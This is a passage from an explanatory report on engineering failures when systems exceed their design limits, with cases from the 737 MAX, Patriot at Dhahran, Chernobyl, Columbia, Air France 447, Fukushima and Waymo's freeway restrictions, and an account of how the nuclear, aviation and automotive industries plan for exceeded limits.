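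MCAS could also activate repeatedly. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS activated again about five seconds after they stopped. The software limited how far each activation could move the stabiliser, but not the total movement. If the pilots undid 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of position after five activations and corrections, even though no activation had exceeded its limit.

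Boeing's safety argument relied on pilots to recognise a false activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had trained for, and respond within about four seconds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes an email from November 2012 showing that Boeing's own pilots took more than 10 seconds in at least one simulator session. Boeing judged that a reaction this slow could be catastrophic. One employee asked whether pilots trained on the system would react fast enough, and a colleague replied that the question needed more analysis.

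Airline pilots were in a worse position than the pilots in the simulator. Boeing had concealed "the very existence of MCAS" from them, according to the congressional report quoted in Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). The faulty sensor also set off other cockpit warnings, so the crews had to deal with several alarms while working out why the nose was pitching down.

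The fourfold increase in MCAS's authority should have prompted a reassessment of the hazard. But AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that Boeing did not share critical changes to MCAS with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, and presented the software as a modification to an existing system. The congressional investigators, quoted by Good Morning America, also found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical. That classification would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA and probably more training for pilots.

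The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames "faulty technical assumptions" by Boeing's engineers, along with secretive management at Boeing and weak FAA oversight. The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it is partly political, but the evidence about reaction times comes from Boeing's own emails.

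Before letting the aircraft fly again, the FAA required MCAS to take data from two sensors. Boeing also changed the software so that MCAS acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. The last two changes limit the total effect of MCAS, which the 2.5-degree limit did not do. Congress later reformed aircraft certification.

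### A third of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

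Engineers originally designed the Patriot for use in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. They expected crews to move each battery often to avoid detection, and to run it for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in one place to guard fixed sites against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5. The battery at Dhahran ran for more than 100 hours without a restart.

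When the Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and processes signals only from that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on accurate time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds using only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost about 95 billionths of a second on every count. The error accumulated, reaching 0.0034 seconds after one hour (36,000 counts) and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours (3.6 million counts).

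A Scud travelling at 3,750 mph, the speed GAO gives, covers about 575 m in that time. GAO's table lists the shift in the range gate as 687 m, which implies a somewhat faster missile. Both figures are well above the shift at which the system lost its target, which was half the gate's width, listed in the table as 137 m and reached after about 20 hours of running.

The higher speed of the targets had also reduced the margin, because the shift is proportional to both running time and target speed. Against an aircraft at Mach 2, the battery could have run for about 50 hours before the gate shifted as far as it did in 20 hours against a Scud, so the error would have taken longer to become noticeable with the original targets. An analyst who considered only the new targets, or only the longer running time, would have overestimated the remaining margin.

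The Army had two weeks' warning. Israeli crews used data recorders on their Patriots, although American commanders had avoided using the recorders for fear of causing a shutdown. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grew steadily, so it would reach 50% after 20 hours, but nobody at the office used the data to work this out. Officials considered the Israeli experience atypical and assumed that other users ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time.

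They did correct the software, and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate. They didn't say how long, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose its targets. The crew at Dhahran could have reset the clock by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, but the message gave them no reason to think they were in danger. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

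GAO was asked to establish what went wrong and what the Army had done about it, and its report makes no recommendations. According to the report, the Army had since run an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems, and planned to keep re-examining the Patriot's algorithms. The clock error prevented the battery from firing at the Scud, but the report does not establish that firing would have destroyed it.

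### Ingenuity's seventy-second flight

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter was the first aircraft to fly on another planet. Its engineers planned up to five test flights over 30 days. It made 72 over almost three years, and the last one wrecked it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built the helicopter, gives its findings in *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024).

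Ingenuity estimated its speed by tracking pebbles and other visible features with a downward-facing camera. Its engineers designed this system for flat, richly textured ground, which was all the first five flights needed. By January 2024 the helicopter had reached a region of steep, smooth sand ripples. Its 71st flight ended in an emergency landing, and the team planned a short vertical hop to check its systems and photograph the area.

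On 18 January Ingenuity climbed 12 m, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter probably hit the slope of a ripple while moving sideways too fast, then pitched and rolled so sharply that the loads on its spinning blades exceeded their design limits. All four blades snapped. The investigators had no eyewitnesses or flight recorder, and consider this sequence only the most likely of several.

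Ingenuity had long since passed its planned five flights without harm. That number was only the length of the test programme, and nothing in the design made a sixth flight dangerous. The terrain was the condition that mattered. The 71 completed flights were good evidence that the helicopter could last, but did not show that it could navigate over smooth sand. Ariane 4's flight record had the same weakness when engineers applied it to Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory.

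Continuing to fly was still a reasonable choice. Ingenuity had already done what NASA built it for and lasted many times longer than planned, nobody was on board, and a crash would only have prevented further flights. The investigation is meant to help designers of future Mars helicopters, which may have to carry scientific instruments over rougher ground.

### What would have caught each exceedance

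A wrong theory is the hardest of these causes to catch, because there may be no change to prompt a review. At Bikini, the planners needed to ask what they would have seen after Mike if the stratospheric debris had come down quickly. Much of it would have landed in the ocean, where their surveys would still have missed it. The 5% figure was therefore little help in deciding which explanation was right, and wider margins around the same assumption could not make up for that.

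The 737 MAX hazard assessment depended on a number that somebody later changed from 0.6 to 2.5. A rule that reopens the assessment whenever one of its numbers changes would have caught this with little effort, but such a rule works only if the people who change the design know which numbers the assessment depends on. It would not have helped at Dhahran, where the battery had no limit on its running time for anyone to change. The crew could pass the 20-hour point without making any decision. A timer that required a restart would have enforced a limit without relying on anyone's beliefs about how crews behaved.

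Ingenuity's operators knew they were outside the original plan. Even so, each good flight makes a slightly harder one seem reasonable, and the people deciding may compare it with the previous flight instead of the original design. NASA could accept that risk because it could lose only a helicopter. An operator with passengers would need to check each new use against the conditions the vehicle was designed for.

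In all four cases, somebody had evidence of trouble beforehand: Plank's report on Mike's cloud, the slow reactions in Boeing's simulator, the Israeli recordings and Ingenuity's emergency landing. The Israeli recordings were the easiest to act on. They showed that eight hours of running used up 20 of the 50 percentage points available, so the Patriot office could have told every crew to restart well before the 20th hour.

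## What happens to an emergency response when events exceed its instruments and models?

People responding to an emergency rely on instruments, models and plans prepared in advance, usually for the accidents the designers thought possible. An event that exceeds the designers' limits may therefore also exceed what the responders can measure or predict. The evacuation of Rongelap started late partly because commanders took the top of a monitor's scale for the actual radiation level. Similar mistakes followed the Chernobyl explosion in 1986 and a debris strike on the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A warning system in an Air France cockpit in 2009 rejected the measurements that showed the danger, and NASA's software flagged true readings of Antarctic ozone as errors.

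### The top of the scale at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, explosions destroyed the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The staff needed to know the radiation level to decide where people could safely work. According to *Deaths due to radiation exposure during Chernobyl Disaster*, a Memorial University teaching page, ordinary Geiger counters stop giving useful readings above about 3.6 roentgens an hour, and the level inside the building was about 20,000 roentgens an hour, more than 5,000 times as high.

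*Actual radiation levels on Chernobyl Nuclear Plant*, an account on a document-sharing site, describes a dosimeter that could have measured the radiation but lay under the rubble, and another that failed when someone switched it on. Most of the others could read no higher than 3.6 roentgens an hour, so the crew could tell only that the true level was higher. About 500 roentgens within a few hours is usually fatal. The reading was consistent with both 3.6 roentgens an hour, at which a worker would take almost six days to accumulate that much, and 20,000, at which it would take 90 seconds.

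Adam Higginbotham's history *Midnight in Chernobyl* (2019) describes a report that the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, signed on the morning of the accident. It gave the radiation level near the reactor as 1,000 microroentgens a second, or 3.6 roentgens an hour, without explaining that this was the highest reading the instruments could show. The plant's head of civil defence had an instrument with a much higher limit, and it also went off the scale, but Bryukhanov did not believe him.

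Five days later, Produnov and Yeremin (1986) reported the same figure in *Report*, a secret Soviet document. They listed up to 1,000 microroentgens a second in the disaster zone and 200 roentgens an hour above the reactor. They did not describe the first figure as an instrument's limit, and it may have been a real measurement. But when a reported maximum exactly matches the top of a common instrument's scale, it is worth finding out which instrument produced it.

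The low dosimeter reading made it easier to believe that the reactor was intact. Night-shift workers spent hours opening valves by hand to try to get cooling water into it, although the explosions had torn away the pipes leading to the core. Several of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. The evacuation of Pripyat, the town beside the plant, began about 36 hours after the explosions. The dosimeters only partly explain these decisions, since managers also discounted the graphite from the core that was lying on the ground outside.

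Instrument limits also made it harder to assess the injured. About 400 workers were on the site that night, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* reports that radiation over-exposed every dosimeter they wore, so none gave a usable dose reading. Doctors had to use other means to assess the 237 people they admitted with suspected radiation sickness.

A reading at the top of the scale is a lower bound, and responders should record it as "at least 3.6". They can also learn more by moving the instrument. Suppose someone walks away from the reactor until the needle comes back on to the scale, at 3.6 roentgens an hour, 500 m away. Radiation from a compact source falls with the square of the distance, so at 10 m it would be 2,500 times as strong, or 9,000 roentgens an hour. This is a crude estimate, because air absorbs some of the radiation and fallout near the instrument adds to the reading.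 Even if the true figure were ten times lower, though, nobody would send a crew in for hours. (A test on which an AI model answers every question correctly likewise gives only a lower bound on its ability.)

### What Crater predicted for Columbia

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damage and the vehicle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs how engineers and managers assessed the strike during the flight.

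The engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch. Analysts at Boeing, a contractor, estimated the size of the foam, its speed (about 750 feet, or 230 m, a second) and its angle of impact. These estimates later proved remarkably accurate. To work out the damage, the analysts used Crater, an equation for how deeply debris penetrates the tiles that protect a shuttle from heat. Leaving out the terms for the tile's own properties, it is:

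depth ∝ *d* × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *ρ*^0.27 × (*V* − *V*\*)^(2/3)

Here *d*, *L* and *ρ* are the diameter, length and density of the debris, *V* is its speed at right angles to the surface, and *V*\* is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating. For debris of the same shape, density and speed, doubling the diameter doubles the predicted depth. The equation can be used to calculate a depth for any diameter, including ones far outside the range of the tests it was based on.

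Those tests used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches (about 50 cm³), because nobody believed larger debris could hit a shuttle. The Board's best estimate for Columbia's foam was 1,200 cubic inches (about 20 litres), 400 times the size of the largest test piece. During the flight, engineers thought the foam might be 640 times the size of that piece.

The foam's density, speed and ratio of length to diameter were all within Crater's validated ranges, but its diameter was 6 inches against a limit of 2. Comparing diameters understates the excess, because the weight of the debris, and so the energy of the impact, depends on its volume, which was hundreds of times greater than in the test data.

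Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile. The wing's aluminium structure might therefore have no protection on re-entry, and hot gas could burn through it.

### Why the engineers discounted the result

The engineers gave two reasons for doubting this prediction. In tests with small projectiles, Crater had predicted deeper damage than actually occurred, so they considered it a conservative tool. The equation also did not account for the dense, strong layer at the bottom of each tile, where they judged the foam would stop.

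Both observations about Crater were correct, but the engineers had seen it overestimate damage only from small debris. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had no theory or experiment to show that it would do the same for a piece 400 times larger. Outside its tested range, Crater could have either overestimated or underestimated the damage.

They may still have been right about the tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported tests in which foam hit a tiled landing gear door at shallow angles and did insignificant damage. The fatal hole was in the wing's front edge, which was made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard, brittle composite.

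For these panels the engineers used a similar equation, which analysts had checked in 1984 against small cylinders of ice. The equation predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. Another analysis had produced 15 possible impact points, one of them on the front edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team concluded that the foam would not penetrate a panel at angles up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

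Density is a poor guide to impact damage when the pieces differ so much in size. An ice cylinder from the 1984 tests, 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long, would weigh about 34 g. The foam weighed about 760 g, or 22 times as much. Foam crushes more easily than ice, so weight alone doesn't determine which would do more damage, but the comparison should have made the team less confident that the foam was less dangerous.

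The team presented its findings on 24 January and stressed that it did not know where the foam had hit and was using Crater far beyond the data behind it. An hour later, a manager summarised the presentation to the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but gave no figures, just as the Patriot office had warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long. The managers asked no technical questions and accepted that the strike posed no safety problem for the flight.

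Engineers had also made three separate requests for pictures of the wing from military cameras or telescopes. Managers asked whether the pictures were a "mandatory need", but the engineers could not say so without knowing how bad the damage was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that this reversed the usual rule by requiring engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe before anyone would check.

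### Firing foam at the wing

After the accident, many at NASA still doubted that foam could have broken a carbon panel, so the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had the idea tested. Engineers at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas used a nitrogen gun to fire a 1.67-pound (760 g) block of foam at panels from other shuttles. They based the block's speed, weight and angle on analysis of the launch film.

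The first shot at a carbon panel was aimed at panel 6 and made a crack 5.5 inches long. Damage like this would probably not have let in enough hot gas to do serious harm. The second shot hit panel 8, the most likely site of the strike on Columbia, at 777 feet (237 m) per second. It made a hole about 16 by 17 inches (41 by 43 cm).

The two results differ partly because the engineers turned the block for the second shot so that its whole edge struck the panel. The second block hit at 25 degrees, steeper than the 21 degrees in the flight analysis, so the shot was not an exact test of the team's conclusion. But the shots disproved the general belief that foam could not seriously damage these panels. They also showed that the panels were far tougher than their specifications required, which may help explain why people at NASA trusted them so much.

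### The Air France 447 stall warning

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, published its final report in July 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, making the measured speeds unreliable. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode with fewer protections. The BEA notes that very high concentrations of ice crystals can exceed the conditions for which manufacturers qualify these probes.

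This change from normal to reduced mode removed an enforced limit on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle is too steep, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. In normal mode, the A330's computers keep the angle below the stalling point even if a pilot holds the control stick fully back, but in reduced mode they only sound a warning. The BEA thinks the pilot at the controls may not have fully grasped the change and may still have believed that the aircraft could not stall.

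The pilot raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It stopped while the aircraft was still deep in a stall, falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

The stall warning went silent by design. The sensors that measure the angle of attack need enough airflow to work properly. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the system treats the angle readings as invalid and turns off the stall warning, mainly to prevent false alarms. *Flying* magazine reported the BEA's observation that flight tests never reach an angle of attack as extreme as the one at which the warning cut out. Ordinary testing was therefore unlikely to reveal the problem.

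About half a minute later, the pilot lowered the nose, which is the correct response to a stall. The angle of attack decreased, the airspeed readings became valid, and the warning sounded again. Anyone relying on the warning could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

It is hard to know how much difference it made that the stall warning stopped and started. The crew had already failed to respond to 54 seconds of continuous warning. The BEA suggests several reasons, including brief earlier warnings that may have seemed false, nose-up commands on a cockpit display, and the pilot's fear that the aircraft was flying too fast. The two co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. Once the angle of attack had reached about 40 degrees, even a crew that understood the situation might not have recovered. The captain, who had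 been resting, returned to the cockpit at about the time the warning stopped, and the investigators are confident that the intermittent warning added to his confusion.

The stall warning was silent both when there was no stall and when the system had no valid data. The BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds. Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012), discussing the report on a pilots' forum, cite a European certification rule that would prevent the problem. It requires a stall warning, once started, to continue until the angle of attack falls back to about the value at which the warning began. Losing the airspeed readings would not be a reason to stop it.

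### Ozone readings below the expected minimum

In May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that average October ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen from around 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead, to around 200. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over all of Antarctica since 1978. According to the popular story, NASA missed the ozone hole because its software discarded the low readings as impossible.

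The software had flagged readings below 180 units as suspect because such low values had not been seen before, but NASA kept the data. Pawan Bhartia, a NASA scientist who worked on the measurements, later recalled that his team noticed a cluster of flagged readings over Antarctica in 1984, while checking data from the previous October. The satellite appeared to be wrong because ground measurements at the South Pole showed about 300 units, but those ground measurements later turned out to be faulty.

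Bhartia's team had already submitted a summary of the satellite results to a conference when the British paper appeared. In 1986, Richard Stolarski and colleagues at NASA published a full analysis in *Nature* that confirmed the loss and showed that it extended across the continent.

The flags therefore helped NASA's scientists find the low readings, although the initial presumption of error and the bad comparison slowed them down. A fixed threshold of 180 units was also a poor way to detect a gradual decline, because an average of 200 would not trigger it even though a third of the ozone had gone. Plotting the October averages year by year, as the British team did, would reveal the decline without anyone having to decide which values were impossible.

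NASA could go back to the flagged readings because it had stored them and had time to reconsider. The pilots of flight 447 needed to know within seconds that the warning had stopped for lack of valid data.

### Plans made for a smaller accident

A correct reading or prediction helps only if responders can act on it. At Chernobyl, the designers had built the system that vented steam from around the reactor to handle a break in one or two fuel channels, but the accident broke far more. The first firefighters arrived equipped for an ordinary fire. The planners of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had no dedicated ships ready to evacuate the islanders.

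On 21 January, during Columbia's flight, Linda Ham, chair of the Mission Management Team, told a meeting that there was not much anyone could do about foam damage. This belief made it seem less important to find out how bad the damage was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later asked NASA to work out what it could have done if it had known.

The most promising option was to send up another shuttle, Atlantis, which was already being prepared for a March launch. With crews working around the clock, NASA could have had it ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. The supplies that removed carbon dioxide from Columbia's cabin would have lasted until 15 February if the astronauts limited their activity. That left five days to launch Atlantis, meet Columbia and transfer the crew by spacewalk. NASA rated the alternative, a repair in orbit with materials from the cabin,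 high risk.

The rescue would have needed a flawless countdown and exposed a second crew to the same danger from foam. NASA would also have had to establish before 22 January that the damage was potentially catastrophic. The engineers were due to report their analysis on 24 January, so even a perfect analysis delivered on time would have been too late for this plan.

The Board recommended that NASA train its flight managers for emergencies beyond launch and ascent, and develop ways to inspect and repair a shuttle's heat protection in orbit. It also wanted an inspection early in every mission, and impact thresholds that would trigger further action. Under these rules, engineers who saw a piece of foam 400 times larger than anything in their tests would have had the wing inspected without first having to prove it was damaged.

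## How do nuclear, aviation and automotive engineers plan for limits being exceeded?

Nuclear, aviation and automotive engineers make planning for exceeded limits part of their ordinary rules, much as the Columbia investigators wanted NASA to do. Their methods differ mainly in what engineers need to know beforehand, such as how to measure the hazard or how the system would fail.

### Accidents beyond the design basis

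A nuclear power plant's design basis is the conditions that its designers must show it can withstand. These include design-basis accidents, such as a large break in a cooling pipe. Designers analyse each accident using pessimistic assumptions, for example that one part of the safety systems also fails. They show that even then, any release of radioactive material stays within authorised limits.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes standards that national regulators draw on. Its design requirements, *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, cover accidents worse than those in a plant's design basis, called design extension conditions. These include the loss of both mains and back-up power, and accidents in which the core melts. Designers may analyse them with realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones. If designers had to meet the strictest requirements for every accident,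 they would have a reason to consider fewer accidents.

Some accidents would release too much radioactive material, or release it too early, for anyone to deal with the consequences. Designers have to "practically eliminate" these accidents by showing that they are physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. The International Atomic Energy Agency covers this in a separate guide, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*.

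The IAEA's glossary also defines a cliff-edge effect, in which a small change in one parameter abruptly puts the plant into a severely abnormal state. If a 6 m flood wall protects all of a plant's electrical rooms, a 5.9 m flood does no damage, but a 6.1 m flood may reach every room. The margin between the expected flood and the top of the wall doesn't measure how much damage a flood above the wall would do. A draft IAEA guide therefore calls for analysts to consider external hazards more severe than those in the design, to measure the margins and look for cliff edges.

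### The tsunami at Fukushima

A cliff-edge effect occurred at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, after a magnitude 9.0 earthquake offshore. TEPCO, the plant's operator, said the shaking was nearly equal to the design basis. The running reactors shut down, and the emergency generators started when the earthquake cut off outside power. The tsunami arrived less than an hour later. PanOrient News' *Full Text of IAEA Expert Report on Japan's Worst Nuclear Crisis* (2011) records an IAEA mission's finding that the plant's defences could withstand waves of at most 5.7 m. The largest waves were more than 14 m high.

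The harm increased abruptly once the water rose above the ground the reactors stood on. The pumps that used seawater to carry away heat stood near the shore, about 4 m above sea level, and reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground about 10 m above sea level. A wave somewhat higher than the assessed height could therefore disable the pumps, but the plant would still have electricity. Once the water passed 10 m, it flooded the buildings, where most of the generators and switchgear were in basements, and three reactor cores melted.

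A standard safety factor of 1.5 would not have protected the plant, because it would have raised the assessed height from 5.7 m to only about 8.6 m, still more than 5 m too low. The assessed height was a derived limit that depended on which earthquakes the analysts thought possible off that coast. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers tried a different assumption and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 m, but managers asked for more study.

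In a passage quoted by International Business Times, the IAEA mission criticised TEPCO because it "did not take interim compensatory measures" when the estimates rose. The mission also criticised the Japanese regulator for not demanding prompt action, and blamed a long-standing belief that the plants' technical design was robust enough. TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors or put a spare generator uphill before settling whether the 15.7 m estimate was right. A higher seawall would have taken years and was much harder to justify on a disputed calculation.

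The Onagawa plant, closer to the epicentre, faced a tsunami of about 13 m. Its owners had built it on ground 14.8 m above sea level. The ground sank by about a metre in the earthquake, but the main buildings stayed just under a metre above the water, which was enough to keep the plant's cooling systems running.

### Stress tests without probabilities

After Fukushima, the European Union had its nuclear operators carry out "stress tests", using calculations and inspections rather than physical trials. Operators calculated how severe an earthquake or flood would have to be before something important failed. They then assumed the plant had lost outside power, back-up power and its normal means of cooling, one after another, however unlikely this was, and worked out how long the staff would have before the fuel was damaged. National regulators reviewed the results, followed by teams from other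 countries.

This made it harder to dismiss an accident by arguing it would never happen. The European Commission reported in 2012 that operators of four reactors would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. It recommended improvements at almost every plant and estimated their total cost at €10 billion to €25 billion. The American regulator ordered plants to prepare for a prolonged loss of power, and operators bought portable pumps and generators that crews could connect wherever the damage allowed.

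A stress test still covers only the hazards that the people running it think of. Raising the water level shows the height at which a generator floods, but it doesn't reveal a hazard that nobody listed. The portable equipment covers part of this gap, because a pump on a trailer is useful after a flood, a fire or an attack.

### The factor of 1.5 in aircraft structures

Aircraft designers start from the limit load, which eCFR, the US government's online rulebook, defines as the maximum load expected in service. For large aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires them to multiply this by a safety factor of 1.5 to get the ultimate load. A structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing, a test that the Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety* (2008) sets out for small aircraft. A large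 airliner's limit for manoeuvres is at least 2.5 g, at which the wings carry 2.5 times the aircraft's weight, so they must survive at least 3.75 g.

Engineers can check the safety factor by loading a wing until it breaks. In 2006 Airbus bent the wings of an A380 test airframe until one failed just short of 1.5 times the limit load, and then reinforced the design. Engineers can measure the factor directly only because load has a physical scale and the company can afford to destroy a test airframe.

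The factor of 1.5 is not always enough. For small aircraft, the eCFR requires a special factor for any part whose critical design value is uncertain, or that may deteriorate in service or vary in manufacture. The margin is meant to increase with uncertainty, but engineers can only add margin for uncertainty they recognise.

Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure* explains that each margin also applies to only one load condition, one place on a part and one way of failing. In November 2001 the tail fin of an American Airlines Airbus A300 broke off over New York after the co-pilot pushed the rudder pedals back and forth. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died. The fin held until the load reached about twice the limit, well above the required 1.5 times. But the certification rules had considered only a single push on the rudder, and a series of alternating pushes could build up a much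 larger load. The FAA added a rudder-reversal condition for new designs in 2022.

### Speed margins and envelope protection

Aircraft designers allow for excess speed by adding one margin to another. They choose a design cruising speed and a higher design dive speed, normally at least 25% above it. They must then show that the aircraft is free from flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration that can tear off a wing, at speeds up to 15% above the dive speed. For a cruising speed of 300 knots, a 25% margin gives a dive speed of 375 knots, and the aircraft must be free from flutter up to about 431 knots.

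The gap can be smaller than 25% if designers calculate how fast the aircraft would go in a specified upset. In that upset, the aircraft starts at cruising speed and descends for 20 seconds on a path 7.5 degrees below its original one, and the pilot then pulls up at 1.5 g. This margin is easier to defend than a round percentage because it is based on something that might plausibly happen, but a steeper or longer dive could still exceed it.

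Flight-envelope protection enforces limits on how an aircraft can be flown. In their normal mode, the computers on Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners hold the load to about 2.5 g however hard the pilot pulls. The Boeing 777's protections make the controls heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can override them. A hard limit like Airbus's makes the safety argument less dependent on pilots, while a soft limit like Boeing's lets them attempt a manoeuvre that the designers ruled out if an emergency calls for it. Both depend on good sensor data. Air France 447 lost its protection against stalling when its speed probes became blocked.

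Protection software can gain authority after it has been assessed, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX when its limit rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Congress's certification reform of December 2020 requires manufacturers of large airliners to give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the crew. They must also report later changes that would materially alter what they submitted, and the FAA must check at several milestones whether a system has changed enough to count as novel or unusual. An increase like MCAS's would be hard to present as a minor change under these rules, provided that the manufacturer disclosed it.

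### Where a driverless car may operate

The developer of a driverless car defines its limits as an operational design domain rather than a single number like a limit load. The domain is the set of conditions in which the automated system is designed to work properly, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the areas in their domain. The manufacturer must also list conditions, such as fog or construction zones, in which the vehicles cannot operate reliably, or explain how the automated system would safely disengage.

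If the car leaves its domain anyway, it may have to reach a minimal risk condition, which the California DMV has defined as a low-risk state that the vehicle automatically enters when its driving system fails or a human driver does not take over. Usually the car pulls over and stops, which works well on a quiet street but less well in the middle lane of a freeway. Police can also send a driverless truck on a detour outside its domain, a case that California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) anticipates.

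An autonomous car's operating limits are much easier to enforce for some conditions than for others. The car can use satellite positioning to determine whether it has left San Francisco, but it has to recognise fog, floodwater or a closed lane from its sensors, and it will not stop for a hazard it fails to recognise. Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, asks in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025) who or what handles a departure from the specified environment, a job that falls to the driver in an ordinary car.

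California also requires a manufacturer to submit a new application before it adds a type of road, drops a restricted condition or raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph. The manufacturer must update its safety case and usually test for another 25,000 miles. The speed rule is rather loose, since raising the maximum from 50 to 65 mph would not require a new application, even though it would increase the braking distance by 69%.

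ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when glare obscures a camera's view. Developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then look for unknown hazards and reduce the risk from known ones. This process covers much of what failure mode analysis misses. But the standard addresses functions that are not good enough for the situation, so it helps little with functions that are more powerful than their designers intended.

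### California's restriction on Waymo

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, had trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026. Waymo's account is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones that road authorities had planned. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

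The recall report gives two causes. Some cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Better recognition would fix only the first cause. Waymo's new software addresses both and also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. The company resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating its fleet four days later.

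On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from all California freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). It did so despite Waymo's earlier corrective actions, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

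Waymo's thirteen entries into construction zones in the spring, and three more after the fix, are better evidence of the risk to road workers than its overall safety record. The company does have a reasonable defence, since nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* cites its figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But that figure is an average over all kinds of driving, and construction zones make up very little of it. A fleet could be far safer than human drivers overall and still be dangerous to people repairing a road at night.

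The DMV could limit its action to freeways because of rules it had adopted in April. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a power to restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions without withdrawing its whole permit. Waymo's cars could keep driving on ordinary streets, but the company has to show that it has corrected the problem before they can return to freeways.

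Waymo had narrowed its own operations in a similar way that spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect that could make its cars slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. According to the report, Waymo had no permanent fix, so it added weather restrictions and updated its maps in the meantime. TEPCO never took this kind of interim measure at Fukushima, though such measures cost a power station much more than a taxi fleet.

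### Indicators that test the safety case

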